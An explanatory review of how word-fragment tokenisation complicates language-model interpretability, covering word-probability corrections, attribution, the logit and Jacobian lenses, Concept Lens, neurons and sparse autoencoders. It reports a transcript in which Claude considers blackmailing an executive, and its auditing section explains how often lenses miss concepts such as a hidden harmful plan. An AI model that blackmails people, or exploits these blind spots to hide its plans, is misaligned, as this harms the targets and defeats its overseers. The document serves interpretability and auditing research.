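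Using only the first fragment would work in this case, but not if that fragment is common. A model might give "_n" a fairly high probability because so many words begin with it, then split the probability for the next fragment between "ort" and the alternatives. The shortcut also affects attribution methods, which need an output to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares models with brain activity using attribution scores for the next word in a story. If the tokeniser splits that word, it uses only the first fragment. For "northeastern" in Llama-2, such a score would describe what made "_n" likely, which could be anything that favours a word starting with n.

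A model's uncertainty about the next word as a whole is even harder to compute, because there is no limit to the number of possible words. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) compares a common shortcut, the entropy of the first token, with an estimate from sampled words of up to 20 tokens. The shortcut can only be too low, since

entropy of the word = entropy of its first token + remaining entropy once that token is known.

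If a model assigns a probability of 1 to the next token being "_n", but two words starting with that token are equally likely, the entropy is 0 bits for the first token and 1 bit for the whole word.

### Where a word ends

Multiplying the fragments' probabilities can also overstate a word's probability. Most current tokenisers mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the token "_low" could be the whole word "low" or the start of "lower". Its probability covers both. If we treat it as the probability of "low" and then multiply it by the probability of "er" to get "lower", we count the probability of "lower" twice.

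Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, show that many recent linguistic studies made this mistake, and derive a correction. Let B be the set of tokens that show that the previous word has ended. The probability of word w after a given context is

p(fragments of w | context) × Σ p(s | context, w) / Σ p(s | context),

where both sums run over the tokens s in B. The upper sum is the probability that w ends where it should. The lower sum is the probability that the word before it had ended, which we take for granted when we ask about the next word.

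Suppose "_low" has a probability of 0.02, and the tokens in B have a total probability of 0.95 before it and 0.7 after it. The corrected probability is 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.95 = 0.0147, and the surprisal rises from 5.6 to 6.1 bits. The correction needs no extra run of the model. With tokenisers that mark the end of a word, like the original version of BPE, the product of the token probabilities needs no correction, because "low" at the end of a word and "low" inside one are different tokens.

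Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with the correction, one of how people read sentences and one of how efficiently languages assign lengths to words. The measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions of both studies stayed the same.

Pimentel and Meister's correction can matter more when one candidate word begins with another. *Professoressa*, the Italian for a female professor, begins with *professore*, a male professor. If a tokeniser's fragments for the longer word start with those for the shorter one, multiplying the fragments' probabilities can never give *professoressa* a higher probability than *professore*, whatever the context. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies the correction to explanations of why a speech-to-text model chose one word rather than another, including words that differ in gender. Without it, a model could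 appear to favour the masculine form because of how the tokeniser splits the words.

Even the corrected figure omits the probability that the model writes the same word with a non-canonical split. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of all the splits, although a well-trained model should give the non-canonical ones very little probability.

The formula also needs a rule for what counts as a word. Pimentel and Meister use spaces and similar separators, and they acknowledge that linguists have no single accepted definition. "Mother-in-law", for example, is usually one word by grammar and several by sound. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a separate program has to decide where each word begins and ends, and it may make mistakes.

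### Tests of words against fragments

Delaunay scored the same 100 inputs by word and by fragment, using Tev1-0.8B, a small decision model. Some inputs were pairs of sentences, and the model had to judge whether the second followed from the first. The others were invented emergency-room notes, and the model had to judge how urgent the case was. For each kind of input, he tested a question with three options and a yes-or-no question.

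He used two main measures. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the probability of the model's answer after removing the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of units, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those units remain, so lower is better, and it is negative if the model becomes more confident without the rest of the text. The results for KernelSHAP were:

| Task | Comprehensiveness, words | Comprehensiveness, fragments | Sufficiency, words | Sufficiency, fragments |
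|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.260 | 0.275 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| Medical notes, three options | 0.453 | 0.469 | −0.065 | −0.042 |
| Medical notes, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.437 | −0.108 | −0.098 |

Delaunay reports that scores for the two units lie within 0.03 of each other for all his methods, though a few sufficiency values differ by up to 0.037, excluding the random ranking he used as a baseline. Replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them had a larger effect, lowering KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on the first task from 0.658 to 0.584.

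The comparison seems slightly unfair to words. In all four tasks, removing randomly ranked fragments lowered the model's confidence more than removing the same share of randomly ranked words, presumably because it damages more words. Fragment scores therefore have a higher baseline for comprehensiveness.

Delaunay concludes that scoring words preserves faithfulness. His experiment supports this for words removed as whole units, but it doesn't test the sum, mean or maximum of fragment scores. It also provides little evidence about heavily split text, because the inputs were in English and many of their words were probably single tokens, for which the two methods score the same thing. Results for a small decision model may not apply to large models that write text.

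*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) tested how well attribution scores for speech models agreed with one another. When scores for small pieces of a recording were combined into word scores, agreement never rose above 0.6. Scoring whole words from the start, by removing them from the recording, gave much more reliable scores on word-based tasks. Pieces of sound are not tokens, but this is some evidence that combining scores afterwards doesn't remove the noise from scoring pieces that are too small.

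Whole words can also be too small a unit to score. One of Delaunay's medical notes gives a blood pressure of 68/40, which is dangerously low. His word-level method scores "68" and "40" separately, although the reading only makes sense as a pair.

### Whether word scores misdescribe the model

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library of the same name that lets users choose scores for tokens, words or sentences. None of the four other attribution libraries in the paper's comparison offers this choice. Interpreto scores words by default, because fragments and the special tokens that models use for formatting "can be difficult to interpret".

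That reason concerns readers, and one objection is that word scores may be easy to read but misrepresent the model, which receives tokens rather than words. Sun calls an explanation "plausible" if people find it understandable, and "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its output. Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can create unjustified confidence.

However, an explanation can be faithful about some changes to the input and uninformative about others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, whose effects the scores must predict within a chosen tolerance. In the "Catalonia" example, removing the name takes the output from 1 to 0, while removing "onia" alone changes nothing. A word score can correctly predict the effect of removing the name without predicting the effect of removing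 "onia". The objection therefore shows that word scores are incomplete, but not that they are false.

Whole-word scores sometimes leave out information that matters. *DePass* suggests that a high score on one fragment can indicate which piece triggers the model's recall of the full word. That is an interpretation, since the score alone doesn't show that any recall occurred. The case for separate scores is clearer when the model fails to form the word, as Llama-2 does with "advance" and "d". A single score for "advanced" would hide the source of the error by crediting the output to a word the model hadn't formed. Separate scores could show that the prediction depended on the "d".

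When the model does join the fragments into a word, its later layers appear to use a representation of the whole word, so a single score for the word also fits what happens inside the model. If the join fails, each fragment needs its own score, and the probe that Busigin and Pinter built to detect failed joins could help identify these cases.

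## Reading internal states as vocabulary tokens

To examine a model's internal states, researchers often use a lens, which can list only tokens from the model's vocabulary. The word "northeastern" has no token of its own in Llama-2, so a lens can't list it, even if the model has formed a representation of the word by the time it processes the last fragment.

Phrases have the same problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on an unfinished sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24, a lens ranked the token "black" eighth. The lens couldn't rank "black hole" because it is two tokens, and "black" alone could also begin "black coffee" or "blackmail".

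### The logit lens

The simplest lens is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method applies the unembedding, which a model normally uses only after its last layer, to the vector h that leaves an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here norm is the rescaling the model itself applies before this step, W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

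A vector from the middle of a model doesn't have to make sense when treated this way, but according to nostalgebraist it often does, probably because each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to represent things in the same way. In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, the top tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they became plausible guesses at the next token, and they often came close to the model's final prediction well before the last layer.

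One test text contained the word "autoregressive", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits after "aut". At "aut", the lens first listed "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". A reader can make sense of these fragments only by attaching them to "aut", which is easy here because "aut" is in the text. Interpreting a fragment is harder when it is the start of a word that the model never writes.

### The Jacobian lens

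The logit lens becomes unreliable in earlier layers because later layers can change how the model represents something. Suppose a middle layer represents Mars by the vector (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and the unembedding row for "Mars" is (0, 1). The logit lens takes the dot product of that row and the middle layer's vector, which gives a score of 0. Applying the later layers' change first would give the right score, 1.

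Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate this change with one matrix per layer. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. It records how much each number in the last layer's vector at position t′ would change if we slightly changed each number in layer ℓ's vector at position t. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The readout is then

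lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Some of an internal state's effects depend on the particular text, so averaging over many texts keeps what the state generally disposes the model to say. Since t′ includes later positions, the J-lens can also list words that the model could use at some point but isn't about to write.

For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". They read the J-lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The top token was "orange" across a range of layers, and in the last few layers it was "edly", the fragment the model was about to write. The vector at a meaningless fragment can therefore hold content unrelated to it, and the layer determines whether a reader sees that content or the next fragment.

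On a question whose answer was "red", the colour of Mars, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in the lower 58% of the model it produced strings such as "vah" and "valea". The J-lens was better at finding intermediate steps like "Mars" on all six sets of prompts tested, though its output was also mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for an intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction. This suggests that the J-lens's directions are closer to the ones the model uses.

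### Why the list stops at single tokens

Both formulas end by multiplying a vector by W, which has one row per token, so they produce one score per token. A more accurate matrix J would improve those scores, but W would still have no row for "black hole".

Gurnee and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their method. In their example, "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads) appears in the J-lens as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together. In a transcript in which Claude considers blackmailing an executive, the lens showed "black" and "ext", the second presumably from "extortion". Photosynthesis appeared only as "phot". The researchers expect some abstract concepts to be spread so thinly over many tokens that they are hard to recognise.

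Better vocabularies would solve only part of this problem. Gong and colleagues tested lenses on concepts that take two to four tokens, and only 37% of their examples were single words that a tokeniser had split. The rest were phrases, like "black hole".

A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts on it relate. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader still has to guess that the model is representing the number of legs a spider has. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens. They don't know whether those readouts were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

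The J-lens calculation doesn't extend easily to longer names. The probability of writing "black hole" is

p("black") × p("hole" after "black").

The second factor depends on a state that exists only once "black" is in the text. To measure how an earlier state affects that factor, researchers first have to make the model write "black", which changes the situation they wanted to inspect.

### Why adding the tokens fails

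Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" does not capture anything specific to the astronomical object. The result only combines the general disposition to output "black" with the general disposition to output "hole". It also ignores word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

Averaging can also rank the wrong phrase first. The score of an averaged vector is the average of the two tokens' scores. Suppose a text about astronomers in a café produces a state that scores 8 for "black", 2 for "hole" and 3 for "coffee". "Black coffee" then gets 5.5 and "black hole" gets 5, even if the state represents a black hole. Since both phrases contain "black", their order depends only on the scores for "coffee" and "hole", regardless of which one "black" describes.

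Experiments confirm that the shortcut works badly. The J-lens found intermediate concepts much less often as their length increased from one to four tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues report that averaging the tokens' scores didn't help.

### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to give longer names a vector of their own. The first, Template Lens, starts from a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead naturally to w and stop just before it. The model under study reads the passages, and the researchers average its vectors at the final position. If μ_w is the average for w, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance matrix, the template is

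t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The template for "blackmail" therefore points in the direction that best separates states in which the model is about to say "blackmail" from those in which it is about to say something else. The calculation treats the word as a whole, so it is the same however many tokens the word has.

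On the blackmail transcript, Template Lens listed "blackmail" where the J-lens listed "black". Over 126 multi-step questions, Template Lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well. It did slightly worse than the J-lens on single-token concepts.

The method has faults that the J-lens mostly avoids. Because a word's template comes from moments just before that word, the method sometimes lists the final answer too early and misses the steps that lead to it. In the last layer, even when the model's next word had a template, it ranked in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked high in many texts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers simply removed them from the list. The most serious fault is that the method can find a concept only if someone has already put it on the list.

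Oracle Lens doesn't need a list. It first trains one model, the reconstructor, to predict the template for any phrase. It then trains another, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given vector. Training rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of the phrases' templates is close to the original vector. The reconstructor stays fixed during this stage, which makes it harder for the two models to develop a code in which phrases don't mean what they appear to mean.

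At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail transcript, Oracle Lens produced the phrase "blackmail him by revealing". This is more informative than "black" or "blackmail" alone. But the phrases together accounted for only 31% of the variation in the vectors on average, after the same kind of rescaling as for templates. The published examples were also selected, so they don't show how often a phrase is wrong.

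### How Concept Lens builds a vector on demand

Concept Lens, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, uses no fixed list and no extra trained models. It works in two stages.

In the first stage, the method collects candidate names. It takes tokens from a lens's ranking, such as "black", and treats each as the possible first token of a longer name. The model receives the original text again, with an instruction to name the concept it would think of while reading. Its answer has to start with the chosen token. For "black", the model might produce "black hole" and "black body". The method keeps the most probable completions.

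In the second stage, it builds a vector for each candidate C and compares it with the state under inspection. The model reads a fixed prompt that tells it to remember C and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The researchers read its vectors h_t(C) at positions in that sentence and compute

v(C) = Σ α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t).

Here μ_t is the usual vector at position t, and the weights α_t add up to 1. Since the sentence about Paris is always the same, what remains after the subtraction should come from C. By that point the model has read all the tokens of "black hole" in order, so the vector can differ from the vectors for "black coffee" and "hole black".

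The method then converts v(C) to the layer being inspected and measures how closely its direction matches that of the state, as seen through the lens. It scores ordinary tokens by the same rule and ranks "black hole" against "black", "gravity" and the rest of the vocabulary to find the top ten.

To check that such vectors identify the right word, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, as in "air" + "port". They built a vector from the pieces and looked for the closest match among the J-lens vectors of the 500 whole words. The right word came first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using only the first piece, or the average of both, found the right word at most 66.8% of the time. In Gemma-3-12B, the average was right 23.4% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the first piece alone.

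This is strong evidence that the vector preserves a word's identity. But the task is easier than reading an unknown state, because the method receives the word as text and has to pick it from only 500 alternatives.

Concept names that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", are harder to tell apart. The researchers found 37 such pairs, with a text for each concept, and counted a pair as a success if the method favoured the right concept for both texts. Guessing would succeed on about nine pairs. Concept Lens succeeded on 19 to 26, depending on the model. It therefore uses more than the first token, but it still failed on at least 11 pairs in every model.

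### Why finding candidates is the bottleneck

The main test used 2,400 unfinished sentences like the one about the event horizon, none of which named the intermediate concept. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept in the top ten at any layer in a wide middle range. The researchers ran Concept Lens with the J-lens and with R-lens, a variant that changes how the matrix is calculated in order to improve readings in early layers. They also built their own version of Template Lens, with 38,400 entries. These are the averages over the five models, which have between 8 and 70 billion parameters:

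| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | In the top ten when added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

For the last column, the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates. Concept Lens then scored about 90%, so most of its failures came from not having the right candidate. The method can't rank "black hole" if it isn't on the list, however clearly the state represents it. Template Lens has the same problem, since its list contained only a quarter of the concepts. Much of the gap between 21.7% and 54.5% therefore comes from which candidates each method had, and less from how well it reads a state.

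The search usually goes wrong at the first token. When the researchers supplied the right first token and the original text, the models completed the name correctly in 89.9% of cases. Given "black" and the sentence about gravity, for example, a model will nearly always continue with "hole", but the search is unlikely to start with "black" if no lens ranks it high enough.

The lens contributes less to the search than this suggests. In a comparison using R-lens, the researchers had the models propose concepts from the text alone. On average, the right concept was among the candidates 54.1% of the time, compared with 61.7% with the lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, the text alone did better, at 61.7% compared with 43.0% with the lens. So in most cases where Concept Lens finds a candidate, a model could have guessed it by reading the sentence.

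One experiment shows that the method's scores depend on the internal state, which supports the view that it reads the state rather than just making good guesses about the text. The researchers kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced the state with one from a paired sentence about a different concept. The share of concepts in the top ten fell from 71.1% to 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from between 60% and 87% to at most about 10% in the other models.

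Another experiment is less favourable to Concept Lens. The researchers ranked the same candidates by how likely the model was to write them after the text, without using the state. In three of the five models, this ranking put the right concept in the top ten only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points less often than Concept Lens did. Because the test sentences describe their concepts well enough for a good guess, they can't show how well the method would find a concept that the text doesn't suggest, which matters most to someone looking for a hidden plan.

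The researchers also give a few examples in which the text reveals less about the model's internal state. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one containing a contradiction. For the contradictory version, Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" high, although the answer gave no sign of a problem. A lens is meant to produce findings like this, but a few chosen examples don't establish how often it would.

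The methods also differ a good deal in cost. Gong and colleagues give these figures for Qwen3.6-27B, in hours on an A100, a processor widely used for AI:

| Method | Preparation | Layers covered | Typical time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 0.05–0.1 hours | 52 | 4.4 seconds |
| Template Lens | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | 52 | 0.56 seconds |
| Oracle Lens | 2,000–4,000 hours | 1 | 5.1 seconds |

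The preparation figure for Oracle Lens is an extrapolation from trial runs, and both Concept Lens and Template Lens also need an existing J-lens.

### Swapping one concept for another

A lens can list a concept that the model isn't using. Researchers test for this by swapping one concept for another inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match.

For two single tokens, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each token's J-lens vector the state contains and swap the two amounts. If the amounts are a for token s and b for token t, the new state is

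h + (b − a)v_s + (a − b)v_t.

When asked to think of a sport, Claude answered "Soccer". After "Soccer" and "Rugby" were swapped in h, with everything else in h unchanged, it answered "Rugby". In similar tests across 14 categories, the new item reached the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

The same swap fails for names that take several tokens. Claude correctly identified the composer of *Swan Lake* as Russian. Swapping the J-lens vector of "tch" with that of "beeth", the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", didn't change the answer. Swapping the two full-name templates changed it to "German", and the reverse swap worked too. This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the composer that the first-token vectors don't capture.

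Gong and colleagues ran 2,400 such swaps in their five models. They counted a swap as clean when the answer for the new concept entered the top ten and the original answer left it. This happened in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials with Concept Lens, compared with 1.4% to 9.8% with their version of Template Lens and under 2% with random directions. The low figures for Template Lens are hard to reconcile with those of Gurnee and colleagues, who found that Template Lens swaps worked about equally well at every length. The two teams used different models, passages and definitions of success, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

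A successful swap does not prove that the model was using the original concept, because adding a vector for "black hole" could push it towards an answer about black holes either way. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding the new concept without removing the old one produced a clean swap in 54.9% of trials, close to the 59% for the full exchange. Only removing the old concept is a more direct test of whether the model needed it, and the original answer then stayed in the top ten in 30% to 43% of trials. But the random control added a direction and removed nothing, so it doesn't show how much removing some other concept would have disrupted the answer.

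### Descriptions in free text

Researchers can also use Patchscopes, the method behind Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, to ask the model to describe the inserted vector instead of repeating a word. The model could answer with a phrase such as "a region of space from which light can't escape", so researchers don't have to work from a list of candidates. SelfIE, a related method, also has the model interpret its own states in ordinary language.

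The weakness is that a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything. Suppose the vector contains little more than "black". The model may well describe it as "black hole", because the two words often occur together. The reader would then see a complete and sensible concept, even though the model added "hole" while describing the vector. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong et al., 2026) found that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted vector.

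The J-lens only multiplies a vector by fixed matrices, so it can't produce a made-up phrase. Its output "black" is incomplete, but the state does point in that direction. Concept Lens is in between. It lets the model generate phrases freely, then scores each one by comparing vectors, without using the phrase's probability. A made-up phrase can still be a candidate, but it has to match the state to rank high.

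Free-text descriptions of a model's internal states are most useful for suggesting what to test. If a description mentions blackmail, a researcher can build a vector for "blackmail", check whether the state matches it, and see whether removing that vector from the state changes what the model does.

### Languages other than English

A concept's name may be one token in English and many in another language, so what a lens can show depends partly on which language the model's internal states are closest to. On a multilingual prompt, the J-lens listed "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Wendler and others used a lens on non-English text and found intermediate states that lined up with English words.

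This helps a reader who knows English, because common concepts can appear under a one-token English name even when the text is in another language. It doesn't help with names and ideas that have no such English token. GPT-5's tokeniser uses two tokens for each letter of Amharic, so a lens on a model with that tokeniser could show an Amharic name only as pieces of letters, many of them unprintable. Concept Lens would then have to start its search from one of those pieces and complete a long sequence correctly. Its reported success rates don't cover such cases, since all the concepts in the main test were English.

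### What an auditor can conclude from a missing concept

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is considering blackmail, and "blackmail" doesn't appear in a J-lens readout. Its absence means very little if the tokeniser splits the word, because the lens then cannot list it. The auditor should at least look for "black" and "ext", and then find out which words they belong to.

With a method that can name longer concepts, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the method finds a concept that is there. Call this rate d, and let p be the probability that the concept is present, as judged before the reading. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the probability that the concept is present although the readout doesn't show it is

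p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If p is 50%, the averages from the main test give these results:

| Reading | d | Probability that the concept is present anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens, open search | 36.6% | 39% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens, open search | 54.5% | 31% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens, concept added by hand | 89.0% | 10% |

An open search that finds nothing alarming should hardly reassure an auditor. Auditors can learn more from a negative result when they test a specific suspicion. For example, adding "blackmail" to the candidates by hand and finding that it ranks low is much better evidence than not seeing it in an open search.

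These figures depend on the accuracy of the rates used to calculate them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have represented every intended concept, in which case some of the misses were correct because the concept was absent. But their sentences pointed to the concepts fairly clearly, and a model's plans may leave fewer clues in the text, so they could be missed more often.

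The wording of a prompt can also make a concept disappear from the readout. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of their sentences as questions, keeping the description and the answer the same. Concept Lens with the J-lens found the concept in 56.3% of cases in Gemma-3-12B but in only 0.3% in Qwen3-14B. A different wording raised Qwen's figure to 4.2%, still far below its 31.5% in the main test. An auditor can't tell from the readout alone whether Qwen answered the questions without forming the intermediate concept, as the researchers suggest, or represented the concept in a way the lens missed.

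The J-lens can miss a concept that the model is using, even when the concept's name is a single token. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read a passage in the past tense. When they asked for the next word, Claude's prediction fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared among the J-lens's top tokens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while Claude was reading the same passage. They also trained a probe to detect tense from the part of each state that the J-lens doesn't read. The probe's score for real past-tense sentences was six standard deviations above normal, although "past" ranked low in the J-lens.

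The researchers conclude that the J-lens shows what a model could readily put into words, and that well-practised behaviour may not pass through that part of its state. They therefore don't claim that reading that part is enough to detect every harmful plan. A longer list of names would help with "blackmail", but not with behaviour the model carries out without representing it in a form it could name.

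## Neurons and learned features that respond to fragments

Researchers use a lens to read a model's whole internal state at one position. They also try to name the separate parts of that state, usually by looking at the tokens each part responds to, so word fragments make this harder too.

Neurons are the simplest part of a model to study. Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of them, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, at every token position. To label a neuron, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and pick out the tokens where its activation was highest. A person or another language model then reviews these tokens, usually with the sentences around them, and names what the tokens have in common. If the list is "dog", "cat" and "fish", the label will be something like "animals".

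When the tokens that most strongly activate a neuron are fragments, the pattern they share may be in the neighbouring tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model. In a collection of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the token "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* ("beauty"). Someone who saw only the tokens would label it a neuron for the pronoun "he".

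Sometimes even the complete word isn't enough to interpret a neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text. For example, if a neuron is active throughout French text, the French fragments that activate it could be otherwise unrelated, and the right label would be "French".

Fragments can also resemble each other only in spelling. "Trem" and "lem" both end in "em", but a labeller looking for a common meaning won't find one.

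### Neurons that join words and neurons that spell them out

In 2022, researchers modified transformers with up to 64 layers to make their neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers, they found many neurons that respond to the last piece of a word. One fires on "ing" when the token before it is "Trend", so it picks out the word "Trending". A list of its top tokens would contain only "ing" and would suggest a label about grammar. Neurons like this were early evidence for detokenisation, which later patching experiments traced in more detail.

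Neurons in the late layers often did the reverse. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", which helps it write "nappies". In effect, such a neuron adds a word to the model's output vocabulary. A labeller can learn almost nothing about the neuron from its top input tokens and has to look at which output tokens it promotes, for example with a lens.

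The researchers counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations, which typically came from about 20 passages. They later became more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly may respond to others when it fires weakly.

The "Schönhe" neuron shows that a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", but not to other phrases containing one of the two words. For each phrase, it found individual neurons that passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons fired on many unrelated sequences. The "Schönhe" neuron, for instance, also fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven". A labeller who had read the German sentences and identified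 the word correctly would therefore have described only a small part of what the neuron does.

A model can still represent a phrase precisely by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each respond, independently, to one in every 100 two-token sequences. Only about one sequence in a million will activate all three. In a larger Pythia model, adding up the activations of three real neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence observed. None of the three would get a good label by itself, because they represent the phrase together.

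### Why learned features follow single tokens

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover such combinations. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In its basic form, it takes a vector a and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec f + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training brings the reconstruction â close to a while keeping most entries of f at zero. Researchers then label the features in the same way as neurons.

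Many of these features track particular tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, attribute this to the SAE's training data. Even in deep layers, the vector at a token's position resembles the one the model would produce for that token alone. Common tokens and short sequences also occur far more often than any particular idea, so an SAE can reduce its errors most by giving them their own features. In a widely used set of SAEs for the smallest GPT-2 model, they estimate that 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences, with some features in both groups. When they labelled the first 21 features of one layer by hand, nine stood for a single token, including "told", "recipe" and "Ste".

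The share depends heavily on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined SAEs from the same set with a much stricter rule. A feature's strongest activation v₁ had to stand well clear of the second strongest, v₂, so that

(v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3,

and one token, ignoring capitals, had to fill at least 12 of the top 20 places. Of 294,912 features across 12 layers, 4,227 met both conditions, which is 1.4%. (The paper gives 17.2%, because it divides the 12-layer total by the number of features in one layer.)

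The researchers then tried to exclude fragments by requiring the token to begin with a space, which left only 364 features. Most single-token features failed this rule, but they can't all respond to fragments, because the rule excludes punctuation attached to a word. It also lets through fragments that start a word, such as "_n".

Automatic labelling seems to work for fragments when a feature represents one fragment and nothing else. A label such as "The token 'Ste'" is then correct, though not interesting. The generated labels contained the feature's own token for 61% of the 4,227 features and 64% of the 364. By subtraction, the figure for the excluded features is also about 61%, compared with 8% for features that don't follow a single token. Some of these matches may be accidental, because short fragments such as "in" occur inside many English words.

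Token lists are less useful when several features share a token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of one public SAE for features whose descriptions mention "the", and lists 15 that fire specifically on that word, in addition to one found earlier. These features' token lists would look identical, so only context could distinguish them. Researchers often call such features token-in-context features.

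Features that seem to represent something abstract may also depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the highest-ranked candidates for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and text, 30% to 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens.

### Taking the token out of the feature

Dooms and Wilhelm tried to free the features from this work by giving the SAE a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. For a token t, the reconstruction becomes

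â = W_dec f + b + T(t),

where T(t) is the table's entry for t. Each entry starts as the vector the model produces for that token with nothing before it, and training then adjusts it. The features only have to account for what the context adds.

With the table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token given alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each SAE from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE. They warn that the sample is too small to give more than a first indication.

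Features can still respond to fragments when an SAE has the table. Among the first 25 features of one such SAE, four responded to part of a word, two of them to a word's second token. This is expected because the table looks up one token at a time. Its entry for "he" is the same in *Schönheit* as in "northeastern", so a feature still has to represent whatever the earlier fragments contribute. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which could capture more of that contribution.

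Temporal SAEs separate the two kinds of information without a table. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, they divide the features into two groups and train one to stay similar across neighbouring tokens, while the other is free to change. In a report on a storm, a weather feature in the first group could stay active through all four fragments of "northeastern", while features in the second group responded to the individual fragments.

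### The Binary Autoencoder's worst-scoring features

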